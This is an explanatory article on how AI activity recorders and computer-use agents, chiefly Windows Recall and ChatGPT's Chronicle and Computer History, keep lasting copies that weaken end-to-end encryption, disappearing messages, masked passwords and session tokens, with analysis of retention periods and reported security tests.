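# How AI agents that keep records undermine encryption, masked passwords and session-only secrets

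## What encryption, masked passwords and short sessions assume about the device

Most everyday computer security either protects information as it crosses a network or limits how long a thief could use it. A messaging app scrambles a text so that the company carrying it cannot read it. A website shows dots in place of a typed password, and after the sign-in it gives the browser a temporary pass that soon stops working. But the information has to be readable at some point on somebody's phone or laptop, because a person has to read the message and a program has to use the pass. Engineers call the device at either end of a communication an endpoint. The protections work best if the endpoint keeps no lasting copy.

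AI products now make that assumption less reliable. A computer-use agent is an AI system that operates a computer by reading its screen or interface and issuing clicks and keystrokes. An activity recorder is software that continuously captures screenshots or interface events so that an AI system can search or use them later. Both work with decrypted information and can leave records. According to CyberInsider's *Signal president warns AI agents are making encryption irrelevant*, Meredith Whittaker, who heads the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, told an interviewer at Davos that encryption remains mathematically sound but that agents built into operating systems bypass the protection it gives in practice. How much users lose depends on what the protections originally promised, which was often less than users suppose.

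### From the sender's phone to the recipient's screen

A message sent from one phone to another passes through the platform's servers, and without further protection the platform could read it. End-to-end encryption prevents this by letting only the sender's and recipients' devices read the message. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2025) follows the route step by step. Suppose Amira writes to Ben that the clinic has a slot on Thursday. Her phone holds the message as plaintext, which is readable, unencrypted content. Before sending it, the phone turns it into ciphertext, a scrambled version that only Ben's phone can unscramble. The platform passes the ciphertext along, and Ben's phone decrypts it with a secret that never left the phone, then displays the message.

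Encryption should ensure that someone who holds only the ciphertext learns nothing about the message except its length, not even its first letter or whether it contains the word "clinic". Formally, no feasible computation can use the ciphertext to guess any function of the message noticeably better than chance. A summary is also a function of the message, so a platform that could extract one from the ciphertext would have broken the encryption, even without recovering the full text.

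This guarantee holds only if the app's code is correct, the device is free of malware, and the users look after their secret keys. It also ends once the text is on Ben's screen. In *Let's talk about AI and end-to-end encryption*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2025) writes of such systems that "they don't dictate what happens to [the data] next". Ben can take a screenshot, make an unencrypted backup, paste the text onto Twitter or hand over his phone in a lawsuit.

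As Knodel and colleagues point out, no technical measure could let people read their messages and also prevent them from showing the messages to someone else. They compare this to a coded letter that a friend has decoded, but note that the friend has to decide to show the letter to others, while a phone can send plaintext copies to a third party without its owner doing anything.

They still think end-to-end encryption is worth having. It protects against a breach of the platform's servers, a prying employee or a government demand to the platform, and experts watch the popular apps closely enough that they would probably discover a secret channel for plaintext. But part of that protection depends on the messaging company having chosen not to be able to read messages, and a different company whose agent runs on the same phone has not made that choice.

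### Keys that the phone throws away

Forward secrecy means that stealing today's keys does not unlock past messages. If one permanent key opened every message instead, an eavesdropper who had recorded a year of Ben's ciphertext could read all of it after stealing the phone that held the key.

Perrin, Marlinspike and Schmidt (2025), in *The Double Ratchet Algorithm*, set out how Signal's protocol achieves it. The two phones share a secret called a chain key. For each message they feed the current chain key, C, into a one-way function (a key derivation function, or KDF), which produces a key M for that message and the next chain key:

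(Cₙ₊₁, Mₙ) = KDF(Cₙ)

The calculation is easy to do but infeasible to reverse. Once a phone has used Mₙ, it can delete both Mₙ and Cₙ. A thief who gets into the phone just before message 500 finds C₅₀₀, but can't feasibly use it to compute the keys for messages 1 to 499. The thief can use it to compute later keys, so the phones also mix fresh secrets into the chain as the two people reply to each other, and the stolen keys eventually stop being useful. The phone does have to store keys for messages that arrive late or out of order, and the designers advise deleting these after a suitable interval.

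The protocol deletes old keys, but it cannot control whether the decrypted messages are kept. Perrin and colleagues warn that the protection could fail if an attacker with deep access to the device recovered deleted keys or deleted plaintext. Plaintext that was never deleted is even easier to get. If Ben keeps his chat history, a thief who unlocks his phone can scroll up and read it without recovering any old keys. Deleting keys therefore protects past messages from someone who holds the device only if the messages have been deleted too.

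### Messages on a timer

Disappearing messages are deleted automatically after a set time. *Disappearing messages for Signal* (moxie0, 2016) announced a timer that anyone could set for a conversation, from five seconds to one week. It applied to every participant, and the clock started for each recipient when that person read the message. In December 2021, WhatsApp added durations of 24 hours and 90 days and an option to switch the timer on for all new chats. Meta's *More Control and Privacy on WhatsApp With Default Disappearing Messages* (2021) compared this to talking in person, with the freedom of knowing that nobody is storing the conversation forever. Signal's *Embrace ephemerality with default disappearing messages* gives much the same reasoning, that words people once spoke and forgot have become permanent data.

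Signal's disappearing-message timer is an agreement between people, which the app carries out on the copies it controls. moxie0 called it a collaborative feature, unsuitable "for situations where your contact is your adversary", since a recipient who wants a record can photograph the screen with another camera. Signal repeats the warning on its current help page. Copies can also survive when nobody intends to keep them. The digital-rights group EFF found that if someone deletes a Signal message after a reply has quoted it, the reply still shows around 70 characters of it. EFF also found that a backup can include whatever messages were visible when the app made it.

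### Why the password turns into dots

The dots in a password field stop people near the user from reading the password, as MDN's *&lt;input type="password"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference page for web developers, explains. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets sign-in rules for federal agencies, says websites should let people display the password while they type it, so that they can check it where nobody is likely to be watching the screen. NIST makes this recommendation in *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of guidelines that it completed in July 2025.

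Masking changes only how a password appears on screen. The browser still holds the actual characters, because it has to send them to the website. A screenshot of the field captures only dots, so masking incidentally gives some protection against an activity recorder, until the user clicks "show password" or pastes the password into a note. It gives no protection against software that receives the password itself. If a user types a password into an agent's chat window so that the agent can sign in, the agent has the password before the website masks it.

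NIST does not allow a website to store passwords as typed. The site must store a salted hash, the output of a one-way function applied to the password and a random value, so that someone who steals the database still has to spend computation guessing each password. A plaintext password in an agent's log is less protected than the hash the website must keep. It may also stay valid for years, because the same rules forbid websites from requiring periodic changes. Websites must force a change only on evidence that someone has compromised the password, and an unnoticed copy in a log does not give them that evidence.

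### Secrets that expire

After a user signs in, the website or service issues a session token, a temporary secret that proves the sign-in has happened, so the user doesn't have to type a password on every page. The browser usually keeps the token in a cookie, a small piece of data that it sends back with each request. The common kind of token works for whoever presents it, so a thief who has it can get in without passing any fingerprint check or entering any code that the sign-in required.

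Safety therefore depends on the token expiring. NIST's *Session Management* requires two time limits, one that runs from sign-in and one that restarts with each sign of activity, and the session ends when either runs out. The user's software must erase or invalidate the token at logout, and a token that works for whoever holds it should not survive a browser restart. These rules apply to the website and the browser, but not to copies made by other programs. If an agent's log contains the token and the browser only erases its own copy at logout, the logged copy keeps working until the website cancels the token or a time limit runs out.

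The term "session" can also be misleading. Apps often receive access tokens, which let them act for the user, and refresh tokens, which obtain new access tokens. NIST warns that both could be valid long after the user has left. But a newer technique, device-bound session credentials, makes the browser prove that it holds a secret without sending it, so a record of the traffic is of little use to a thief. The browser can keep the secret in protected storage.

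One-time codes have the shortest lives. Under NIST's rules, a user must complete a sign-in within ten minutes when the code is sent to a phone, and an authenticator app's clock-based code must change at least every two minutes. A website may accept each code only once, so a used code in an old log is harmless. But an unused code that is still fresh works for whoever enters it first, and NIST classes these codes as not resistant to phishing, in which a fraudster tricks someone into handing over a secret. The key that the app uses to compute its codes lasts as long as the authenticator does, so anyone who copied it could keep producing valid codes.

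### How agents come to keep copies

An activity recorder is designed to build an archive, so it captures whatever appears on the screen, whether or not the user has asked for anything. *AI Agents and the End of Endpoint Privacy* (Nabil Benamar, CircleID, 2026) gives Windows Recall as an example of an always-on recorder. If the recorder captures Ben's screen while Amira's message is showing, her disappearing-message timer will later delete the message from the app but not the captured image.

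A computer-use agent gathers data for a narrower purpose, to see what it is doing. To arrange a dinner, it may take a screenshot after every click or read weeks of chat to learn who is free. Benamar notes that an agent with full access to other apps can read messages, record the screen and send all of this data to the AI company for processing. Some of the data may be deleted when the task ends, depending on the retention period, which is how long a copy is kept before deletion. The copies on the user's machine and the company's servers can have different retention periods.

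Agents also keep some records on purpose. Chat logs record what the user typed, said or uploaded and how the system replied. Knodel and colleagues observe that providers commonly collect this data on central servers by default, and that users may not be able to see the logs. Agent memory is information an agent saves from one task or conversation and can use in later ones. In *Apple's Siri AI or more shouting into the void about private agents* (2026), Green describes two ways to build the dinner-planning assistant. It can search the user's messages when asked, or it can read them continuously and store a "memory" of facts that might be useful later, which saves computation. He writes that both can do the same job, but the second produces an artifact that may be highly sensitive. In his example, the messages include the fact that an imaginary guest, Mike, is allergic to Szechuan peppercorn,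 which is useful to remember, and the fact that he is having an affair.

This kind of memory is a derived copy (text, a summary or an index made from captured data), and it can outlast the original capture. Even after someone deletes the chat and every screenshot of it, the memory will still contain the sentence about Mike's affair.

### What changes from a screenshot taken by a person

Recipients could always take screenshots, and Signal admitted this from the start. Ben's agent doesn't break end-to-end encryption, strictly defined, when it reads what Ben can read. But its copying differs from screenshots in method and scale.

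Software copies messages by default, including the many that nobody thought worth keeping, and makes them searchable, whereas a person takes a screenshot of one message for a reason and usually forgets about it. A question about Amira's health that would have taken Ben an evening of scrolling to answer now takes seconds, whether Ben or an intruder on his computer is searching. Bruce Schneier's *Personal AI Assistants and Privacy* (2024) includes a comment, from the week Microsoft announced Recall, that security practice treats much data as out of reach because nothing ever stores it or because encryption covers it in transit, and that this fails once the endpoint writes the data to disk. The commenter added that encrypting the disk would help little if anything running under the user's own login could query the archive. Another commenter worried that investigators could no longer narrow down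 what an intruder might have seen after a break-in. These were first reactions to an announcement, and nobody had tested anything, but the reasoning holds for any archive of this kind.

The other party is also less likely to know about the agent. Amira cannot tell whether Ben's phone runs one, and nobody asked for her consent. Ben may not be sure either. When Google gave its Gemini assistant access to WhatsApp on Android by default in July 2025, many users learned of it only from an email, according to Benamar.

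The abstract of *AI Agent, AI Spy*, a talk Signal's leaders gave at a Chaos Computer Club congress in December 2025, describes end-to-end encryption as "effectively useless" where the operating system can take a screenshot of the decrypted message. Whittaker went further in October 2026, in remarks that Benamar quotes, and warned of "the elimination of the possibility to provide privacy as an independent application developer". Signal's leaders know the problem at first hand, but they also have an app to defend, and "useless" seems too strong. Even with a recorder on Ben's laptop, encryption still keeps the message from the platform and from anyone tapping the network. It does the same for every conversation in which neither side runs such software, though Amira can no longer tell which conversations those are.

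### How long a copy stays dangerous

The danger from a stored copy depends on what the copy contains. A copied credential, such as a password, token or code, is useful to a thief only while the website still accepts it and only while the copy exists. Its exposure is therefore the shorter of two times, its remaining validity and the copy's retention period:

exposure of a credential = min(remaining validity, retention period)

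Message content has no validity to run out. It stays exposed for as long as any copy survives, so the longest-lived copy decides:

exposure of content = max(retention periods of all copies)

The following numbers are invented, to show how the rule works.

| What the agent copied | Remaining validity | Where the copy is | Exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A session token | 1 hour | A log with 30-day retention | 1 hour |
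| A password that the user never changes | No end date | The same log | 30 days |
| A disappearing message with a 24-hour timer | Does not apply | A summary in a memory with no expiry | No end date |

If an agent keeps its log for 30 days, a session token in it that expires after an hour is useless for the rest of that time, but a password recorded beside it works throughout. The message is the worst affected, even though only its sender had explicitly asked for deletion.

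Each secret needs a different remedy. Cutting the log's retention from thirty days to one would limit the password's exposure to a day but wouldn't protect the token or the message. Shortening the token's life helps only the token. Changing the password makes every copy of it useless at once. Nobody can change a message that someone has already read and summarised, so only deleting the memory would help Amira, and she may not know it exists.

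The rule is based on time, which is a poor guide to harm. Someone with a live token can do serious damage in an hour, while a note that the clinic has a slot on Thursday may be of no interest by Friday. The rule also works only if nobody reads the log before it is deleted. A thief who copies the password on day 29 can keep it for as long as they like, and only changing the password will end the exposure.

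## Windows Recall and its store of screenshots

Microsoft announced Windows Recall, the best-known activity recorder, on May 20, 2024. It was a leading feature of Copilot+ PCs, a new line of Windows computers with a chip for running AI models. Recall took a screenshot every few seconds, extracted its text and stored everything in a database on the computer. Someone who remembered seeing a red sofa on a website could search for "sofa" and find the page. Microsoft presented Recall as a photographic memory and stressed that the screenshots, which it calls snapshots, never left the computer.

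### The first version and its withdrawal

Before Recall went on sale, security researchers found that its database was unencrypted. One of them, Kevin Beaumont, tested it with an off-the-shelf infostealer, malware that collects valuable data and sends it to a criminal. Microsoft's security product for businesses detected the malware but took more than ten minutes to deal with it automatically. By then the Recall data was "already long gone", according to Beaumont's account, quoted by Willison (2024) in *1st June 2024*. Alexander Hagenah, an executive director at the Swiss stock-exchange company SIX, published a tool that extracted the database's contents.

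These computers encrypt their disks, but that protects a drive only while the machine is off or after a thief has removed it. Once the owner signs in, Windows decrypts files for any program the owner runs, including malware. Storing the data locally didn't help either, because the infostealer was on the same machine. More generally, Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that running an AI system locally determines where the computing happens, but not what the system keeps or who can access it.

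Microsoft first tried to fix the design without delaying it. In its June 2024 post *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs*, it promised "just in time" decryption, so that snapshots would be readable only when the user proved who they were. On June 13, five days before the planned launch, it called the launch off. AleksandarK reports in *Microsoft Delays Controversial "Recall" Feature for Windows 11 24H2* that Recall would go first to the Windows Insider Program, whose members volunteer to test unfinished versions of Windows.

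### The redesign, step by step

Microsoft published Recall's new design on September 27, 2024, in *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture*. Suppose Amira has set her message about the clinic to disappear after 24 hours, and Ben opens it on his laptop, which has Recall.

Recall saves snapshots only if Ben opts in, which he can do without Amira's agreement. The first version was on unless the user turned it off. Each person with an account on the laptop chooses separately and can see from an icon whether Recall is saving snapshots. On computers that an employer or school manages, Recall is absent by default. Administrators can make it available, but Microsoft's documentation says they cannot start saving snapshots on a user's behalf.

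Before Recall takes its first snapshot, Ben has to register his face or fingerprint with Windows Hello, the Windows sign-in system, and open Recall once. From then on, Recall periodically takes a snapshot if the screen has changed since the last one. It doesn't record sound or continuous video. It stores each snapshot with the time, the title of the window and how long Ben spent in the app.

Next, software on the laptop extracts the text and converts both text and images into vectors, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar content. A search for "doctor" can then find a message that mentions a "clinic" but never uses the word "doctor". Microsoft acknowledges that these vectors may reflect private information in the snapshots, and encrypts them too. Chung and Badhe treat the snapshot, the extracted text, the vector and any summary as separate stored objects. One message from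 Amira can therefore leave several records on Ben's laptop, most of them derived from the snapshot.

Recall encrypts each snapshot with a separate key. It protects those keys with another key, which comes from the laptop's security chip, the Trusted Platform Module, and is tied to Ben's Windows Hello identity. A thief who moves the drive to a different computer can't decrypt the snapshots without the chip, and another person with an account on the same laptop can't decrypt them without Ben's identity.

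Recall does all its decryption and searching in a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor or virtual machine meant to keep the rest of the system, including its operator, from reading the data inside. Apple and WhatsApp use such environments on remote servers, but Recall's is on the user's laptop. Windows isolates part of the laptop's memory, which even an administrator or the core of the operating system is not supposed to be able to read.

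The last step is to show Ben the picture. When he opens Recall, Windows Hello checks that he is there, and the protected area decrypts what he asks for and sends it out for display. Microsoft acknowledges in its post that the part of Recall Ben sees runs outside the protected area and is "untrusted in this architecture". His access expires after a time, and Recall limits how fast anyone can send it requests. Microsoft says these measures restrict malware that tries to "ride along" when the user signs in.

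Microsoft's attack specialists spent months testing the design, and an outside security company reviewed it and tried to break in, though the post did not name the company or give its results. A summary in Windows Central's *Anything sensitive is always encrypted* described the data as "no longer readable by third-party apps and users". This was a stronger claim than Microsoft's own description, which did not rule out other software receiving data after the user had unlocked it.

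### What the filter caught and missed

Microsoft released the redesigned Recall to Windows Insiders on November 22, 2024, and announced it that day in *Previewing Recall with Click to Do on Copilot+ PCs with Windows Insiders* (2024). It included a sensitive-information filter that was on by default. The filter uses a classifier that runs on the computer and is also part of a Microsoft data-protection product for companies. If the classifier detects information such as passwords, national ID numbers or credit card numbers, Recall does not save the snapshot. However, Microsoft's *Privacy and control over your Recall experience* says only that the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such data.

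In December 2024, a journalist tested Recall for the Tom's Hardware article *Microsoft Recall screenshots credit cards and Social Security numbers*. He displayed made-up personal details on the screen in several ways and checked what Recall had saved.

| What was on the screen | Did Recall save it? |
|---|---|
| A card number, a username and a password in Notepad, with the name of a card beside the number | Yes |
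| A Social Security number, name and date of birth in a loan application, open as a PDF in the browser | Yes |
| A card number in a web form he had built, which asked for a credit card number in so many words | Yes |
| The card payment pages of two online shops | No |

He got the same results with a real credit card number of his own. When he asked Microsoft for comment, it pointed to its earlier promise to keep improving the filter. One person tried a few screens on a preview version, so the test can't give an error rate, and the filter may well have improved since. But it failed on ordinary material, since plenty of people keep card numbers in text files and fill in PDF forms. The Notepad failure matters most for passwords. Masking already hides them in a website's password field, so the filter is needed when a password appears on the screen in plain text, and in this test it missed one.

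Users can also tell Recall to ignore whole apps, and to ignore particular websites in Edge, Firefox, Opera and Chrome. It skips private browsing windows in these and other Chromium-based browsers. Microsoft says the website filter applies to the tab in front, so parts of a filtered site can still appear in a snapshot through the browser's history or as content embedded in another page. If an employer connects a data-protection product to Recall, Recall cuts the sensitive window out of the snapshot and keeps the rest.

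Amira's message would not fall under any of the types of data that Microsoft names, because a sentence about a clinic appointment has no recognisable format, unlike a card number. Ben could exclude his messaging app from Recall if he thought of it, but Amira has no such setting on her side. *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?*, by the security company Kaspersky, similarly notes that Recall will store view-once photos if just one person in the conversation uses it. Signal began blocking Recall's snapshots of its Windows app in May 2025, as Schneier noted in *Signal Blocks Windows Recall* (2025).

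### The 2025 launch and the retention settings

Microsoft released Recall to owners of Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. The company had planned to do so the previous October, according to ITPro's *Third time lucky?*. Despite the changes, the University of Pennsylvania's information security office warned on April 14 of "substantial and unacceptable security, legality, and privacy challenges" and urged the university's administrators to disable Recall.

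Users can set the retention period for snapshots to 30, 60, 90 or 180 days, or choose no time limit. The default was originally no limit, but Microsoft changed it to 90 days for new Copilot+ PCs, starting with test builds of Windows 11. Employers and schools can impose one of the four fixed periods. According to Microsoft's documentation for administrators, if they set none, Recall deletes nothing until it has used up its share of the disk, and then deletes the oldest snapshots first. By default, that share is 25 GB on a computer with 256 GB of storage, 75 GB on one with 512 GB, and 150 GB on one with a terabyte or more. Without a time limit, people with bigger disks therefore tend to keep a longer history without choosing to.

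By default, Ben's snapshot of Amira's message can last 90 days, although she chose 24 hours. Ben can delete it sooner if he remembers it. Recall lets him delete a single snapshot, a stretch of time, or everything from one app or website.

Chung and Badhe found no evidence in Microsoft's public documentation, as it stood in July 2026, that deleting a snapshot also deletes the extracted text, the vectors, the index entries and any backups. They did not test the software, so Recall may still delete all of these. They rated its handling of retention at level 2 on a scale from 0 to 3, because Microsoft documents what Recall stores and for how long, but level 3 requires evidence that the derived copies and backups are deleted too. Both work for Google, a competitor, but none of the four products they examined, one of which was Google's, reached level 3.

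In the European Economic Area, users can also export their snapshots to other apps and websites. They can export the last 7 days, the last 30 days or everything, or turn on continuous export, which Windows reminds them about every 30 days. The exported files are encrypted, and the user gives the receiving app a code to open them. The other company's retention period then applies to its copy, and deleting the original in Recall doesn't delete that copy.

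### Hagenah's second report

Hagenah returned to Recall in 2026. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, he considered the new storage's encryption sound and its protected area "rock solid". But once the user had unlocked Recall for viewing, other software running in the same user's account could, without administrator rights, read the decrypted screenshots, along with their text and details such as times. Hagenah said the full contents of the archive could be extracted this way.

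He also reported weaknesses that did not depend on an unlock. Software in an ordinary account could delete Recall's data, which might hamper an investigation after a break-in, and could obtain screenshots and some accompanying details without a Windows Hello check. iTnews does not say how many screenshots were involved.

Hagenah had sent Microsoft a full report of the main finding on March 6, 2026. The company closed the case on April 3, saying that the behaviour "operates within the current, documented security design of Recall". It argued that this wasn't a vulnerability, since the attacker already had to be running software as the signed-in user, but it didn't dispute that the demonstration worked.

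### Which attacker the design stops

Both sides can cite Microsoft's 2024 post. Microsoft wrote that software outside the protected area never gets direct access to snapshots or keys, and receives data only after the user has authorised it. Hagenah's program was consistent with that statement, because it received data after the user had authorised it. But Microsoft also wrote that the protected area was there to guard against malware operating on the machine, and that the time limit restricts malware that tries to "ride along" with the user's sign-in. His program did essentially that. Microsoft can defend its reply as a reading of the text, because "restricts" is weaker than "prevents", but a customer who had read the post would still have been entitled to expect more protection.

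It is more useful to ask whom the redesign keeps out.

| Who wants the archive | What stands in the way | Does it work? |
|---|---|---|
| A thief with a switched-off laptop | Disk encryption, and keys tied to the security chip | It should |
| Another person with an account on the laptop | Keys tied to the owner's Windows Hello identity | It should |
| Malware in the owner's account while Recall is locked | Encryption and the protected area | Mostly, apart from the lesser access Hagenah reported |
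| The same malware after the owner unlocks Recall | A time limit and a limit on requests | No, by Hagenah's account |
| Someone at the keyboard who knows the owner's PIN | Nothing, if the PIN works as a fallback | No, in the test by Tom's Hardware |

Microsoft has a reasonable argument that Recall's archive shouldn't be blamed when a computer is already compromised, as with the malware in the fourth row. Windows lets ordinary programs take screenshots, so malware running as the user can take its own, however Recall is designed.

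The reason is that malware's own screenshots begin on the day it arrives. If it goes unnoticed for a time D, and Recall keeps snapshots for a retention period R, then the stretch of screen activity that a thief can see is

without Recall: D

with Recall, once unlocked: D + R

If an infection lasts an hour and Recall keeps snapshots for the default 90 days, the thief gets three months of Ben's screen instead of one hour. The message Amira thought had disappeared in July is still there in September. The limits on time and requests were supposed to contain such a loss, but if Hagenah is right that the full contents could be extracted, they did not confine it to the few snapshots the owner had wanted to look at.

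The redesign still helps against malware that is removed quickly. In Beaumont's 2024 test, the data was stolen within about ten minutes, whether or not anyone had opened Recall. Hagenah's main finding was that malware now has to be present when the owner unlocks Recall, so an infection that security software removes in ten minutes will often steal nothing. Malware that survives for weeks probably won't have to wait long for an unlock if the owner uses Recall. The redesign therefore best protects people who seldom open the archive, who also have the least reason to keep one.

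Microsoft is right that its engineers built what they had described, but Hagenah has the better case on the question that matters to users. The 2024 test that helped end the first version used an infostealer running in the owner's account, and the second version stops that kind of attack only some of the time. Windows Central's headline *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not* describes the actual design much more accurately than the one the site ran in 2024.

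### Why an encrypted archive is still an archive

Even if Microsoft fixed everything Hagenah found, Amira's message would still be on Ben's laptop. Encryption restricts who can read that copy, but the copy stays until the retention period ends. *ScreenTrack* (2020), an academic prototype that recorded a computer's screen to help people find documents again, treated encryption and retention as separate features. Encryption would keep other people from seeing the images, while "ephemeral" meant storing only the last few days of them.

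Signal's protocol makes old ciphertext unreadable even to Ben, because his phone deletes each message's key after using it. Recall can't delete its keys after one use, because it exists to show Ben what was on his screen weeks ago and needs a working key for as long as it keeps the snapshot. Each snapshot has its own key, so destroying that key would make the picture permanently unreadable, but somebody would have to decide when to destroy it, which means setting a retention period. The extracted text and the vectors would have to be deleted at the same time.

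While the keys exist, anyone who can unlock the archive, or persuade Ben to, can read it without defeating the encryption. Tom's Hardware found that after the initial setup a four-digit PIN worked in place of facial recognition, and that the timeline could be viewed from another computer through a remote-access program. Microsoft sensibly permits the PIN so that people don't lose their data when a sensor breaks, but the PIN also lets in a partner who has watched Ben type it. Chung and Badhe mention that an authorised user of the same device might search an abuse survivor's history, and that someone might compel journalists, doctors and lawyers to give access.

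### Recall in late 2026

Microsoft still labeled Recall a "preview" on its privacy page in July 2026, more than a year after launch. Because Recall needs recent hardware with an AI chip, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 computers could run it in April 2026, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026). When GeekWire asked about plans to make it more widely available, Microsoft pointed to blog posts from 2024 and 2025. The journalist Zac Bowden had reported in January that the company was rethinking Recall as part of a retreat from putting AI throughout Windows.

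In October 2026, news emerged that Microsoft was testing a different kind of memory tool, Project Pantheon. It lets people save selected content and search it later with AI, without recording the screen (Huculak, 2026, *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs*). The app was then called Context Vault, and users had to install it themselves from Microsoft's app store, according to TechRadar's *Literally never in my life wanted a tool like Recall*.

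The 2024 redesign protected Recall's archive better, but the archive still held nearly everything. Context Vault would leave most things out, so malware that got past the protections would have less to steal. Amira's message would be stored only if Ben chose to store it.

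## ChatGPT's Computer History and its lasting memory files

OpenAI released two activity recorders for the Mac in 2026. Chronicle took screenshots, as Recall does. Computer History, which replaced it in August, records clicks, typing and on-screen text. Both send their recordings to OpenAI's servers, where an AI model turns them into written summaries. Both delete the recordings within hours or days, but the summaries go back to the user's Mac and stay there until somebody deletes them.

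### From screenshots to a log of events

Chronicle came out on April 20, according to Neowin's *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* (2026). It was an experimental feature of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, for Pro subscribers. People who use such agents often have to explain the same project in every conversation. Chronicle recorded the screen so that they could mention "this error" and Codex could work out which one they meant.

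Computer History launched on August 13 for Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI launches Computer History in ChatGPT for macOS*, reports that OpenAI rebuilt the system rather than renaming it. The new version uses fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, and OpenAI says it gives users more privacy controls. It records clicks, typing, keyboard shortcuts and switches between apps. It also collects text through the accessibility interface, the operating-system channel that lets assistive software read and control other apps. Screen readers for blind people use this channel to get the words of a message without a picture of the screen.

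Kaspersky's *Dear diary* reports that if Ben watches a video, Computer History can read its title and description but cannot see the footage. If he browses photos, it gets the names of files and folders. From a video call it gets only the title of the meeting window, unless live captions are on. A view-once photo, which Recall could store, should therefore leave only the text around it. The change protects written messages much less, because the accessibility interface supplies their exact characters. Computer History also reads text as Ben types it, so it could presumably capture a draft he never sends.

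Chronicle was not available in the EU, the UK or Switzerland, and neither was Computer History at launch. A week later, on August 20, OpenAI made Computer History available to Pro users in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, according to its *ChatGPT release notes* (2026). OpenAI announced the same change for Business customers.

### Where the data goes

The user must turn on Memories, the setting for Codex's agent memory, and then Computer History before recording can begin. The user also chooses which apps and websites to include and approves the Mac's permission prompts. These don't include the screen-recording permission that Chronicle needed.

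The app then writes events to temporary files on the Mac, where they remain for up to 48 hours. According to *Chronicle*, OpenAI's documentation for the Chronicle feature, Chronicle deleted screenshots older than six hours, but only while it was running. OpenAI did not explain there what happened to screenshots still on the disk when someone quit the app.

The app periodically sends recent events to OpenAI's servers, where a Codex session hidden from the user summarises them. Chronicle sent selected screenshots, the text extracted from them, their times and the locations of files on the Mac to be summarised in the same way. OpenAI says that for both products it does not keep the raw material after processing, unless the law requires it, and does not train models on it. But the data leaves the Mac even if Ben never asks ChatGPT a question, and he cannot verify that OpenAI deletes it.

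MacStories' *Hands-On with Computer History* includes part of one of the resulting files. The full file was nearly 700 words long. It listed the apps the reviewer had used, summarised the work and then described it in detail. It recorded that the reviewer had "briefly exchanged messages with" a named colleague, and listed the conversation again under "important non-obvious context about the user". A new file appeared every ten minutes, so if every file were that long, an eight-hour day would produce 48 files and more than 30,000 words.

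When the summaries could help answer a user's later question, the app sends the relevant parts to OpenAI again as context for the chat, possibly with some of the recorded events. Kaspersky notes that OpenAI then stores this material under the same rules as any other chat. Those rules allow training if the user's settings permit it, and OpenAI says the settings for individual accounts permit it by default. Information from an event can therefore reach a future model through a chat, although OpenAI does not train on the event files themselves.

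| Stage | Chronicle | Computer History |
|---|---|---|
| Raw capture on the Mac | Screenshots, 6 hours while Chronicle is running | Event files, up to 48 hours |
| Raw capture on OpenAI's servers | Until processing ends, unless the law requires longer | The same |
| Summary on the Mac | Until the user deletes it | The same |
| Summary used in a chat | As long as OpenAI keeps the chat | The same |

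### A message that Ben reads once

Suppose Ben now uses a Mac and has turned on Computer History without excluding his messaging app. At 9:03 on a Monday in September, he reads Amira's message about the clinic and closes the app. She has set the message to disappear after 24 hours.

Within about ten minutes, the ChatGPT app has sent the events to OpenAI and received a summary. It might include the line "Read a message from Amira about a clinic appointment on Thursday." On Tuesday morning the messaging app deletes the message, and by Wednesday morning the event file is gone too. In December the line is still on Ben's Mac, and if he asks ChatGPT to help him plan a visit to Amira, the app may send it to OpenAI as context. If it does, OpenAI has a copy in the chat three months after the message disappeared.

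The line about the clinic is invented, and a real summary might leave it out. The part of the file that MacStories published names the reviewer's colleague but does not include the content of their messages. ChatGPT correctly answered a question about that conversation, but the reviewer did not establish whether the answer came from the summaries. Kaspersky expects the files to contain the most important parts of people's conversations. It points out that this copy remains after the messages self-destruct, unless the messaging app's window is marked as private.

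### What deleting the raw data achieves

Because the longest-lived copy decides how long a message stays exposed, the two products give the same result for the line about Amira:

Chronicle: max(6 hours, no end date) = no end date

Computer History: max(48 hours, no end date) = no end date

OpenAI now keeps the raw capture for 48 hours, eight times longer than before, but this doesn't change how long the appointment stays on record. Cutting the 48 hours to one minute wouldn't shorten that time either.

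Deleting the events does remove whatever the summaries left out. Kaspersky cites tests by digital forensics researchers in which two hours of normal computer use produced around 3,500 events. At one summary every ten minutes, each would have to condense about 290 events. Much of the exact wording will be lost, along with many details the user saw only in passing, and a thief who arrives on the third day won't find them. But the model is supposed to keep what may be useful later, such as names, subjects and dates, and someone prying into Amira's life would want much the same things.

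A summary can also add information. The MacStories file described the reviewer's visit to ChatGPT's settings as "likely related" to the article in progress. That inference was harmless and clearly worded as a guess. If a summary described Amira as ill when she had only booked a routine check-up, Ben would have no event file to check it against after 48 hours.

### Passwords, private windows and excluded apps

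According to Kaspersky, Computer History does not read masked password fields, because the app receives only what the operating system shares with assistive software. Kaspersky does not describe a test of this. As with screenshots, the protection ends once Ben types the password into a note, where Computer History can record it. Kaspersky's statement that the summaries contain no passwords or card numbers therefore seems too strong, unless the model that writes them always leaves such things out.

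OpenAI says Computer History never includes private browsing. This helps Ben if he reads his messages in a private browser window, but not if he uses a separate messaging app.

In the settings, a user can list the apps and websites that Computer History should ignore, or list the only ones it may record. The second option is safer for someone who often installs new software, because Computer History won't record a new app until the user adds it to the list. The MacStories reviewer used the first option and excluded Apple's Passwords, Keychain Access and the password manager 1Password before starting.

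Tarre reports that these choices apply to future collection. If Ben excludes his messaging app on Friday, Computer History stops recording it, but Monday's line about Amira stays in the summary. Exclusion also applies to the app, not the information in it, so if Ben copies the appointment into a calendar he has not excluded, Computer History can record it there.

### Why other programs can read the files

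OpenAI saves the summaries as Markdown, a plain-text format. A Mac normally gives a program the same access to ordinary files as the person who started it, so any software running in Ben's account, including an infostealer, can open the summaries. Disk encryption doesn't prevent this while he is signed in.

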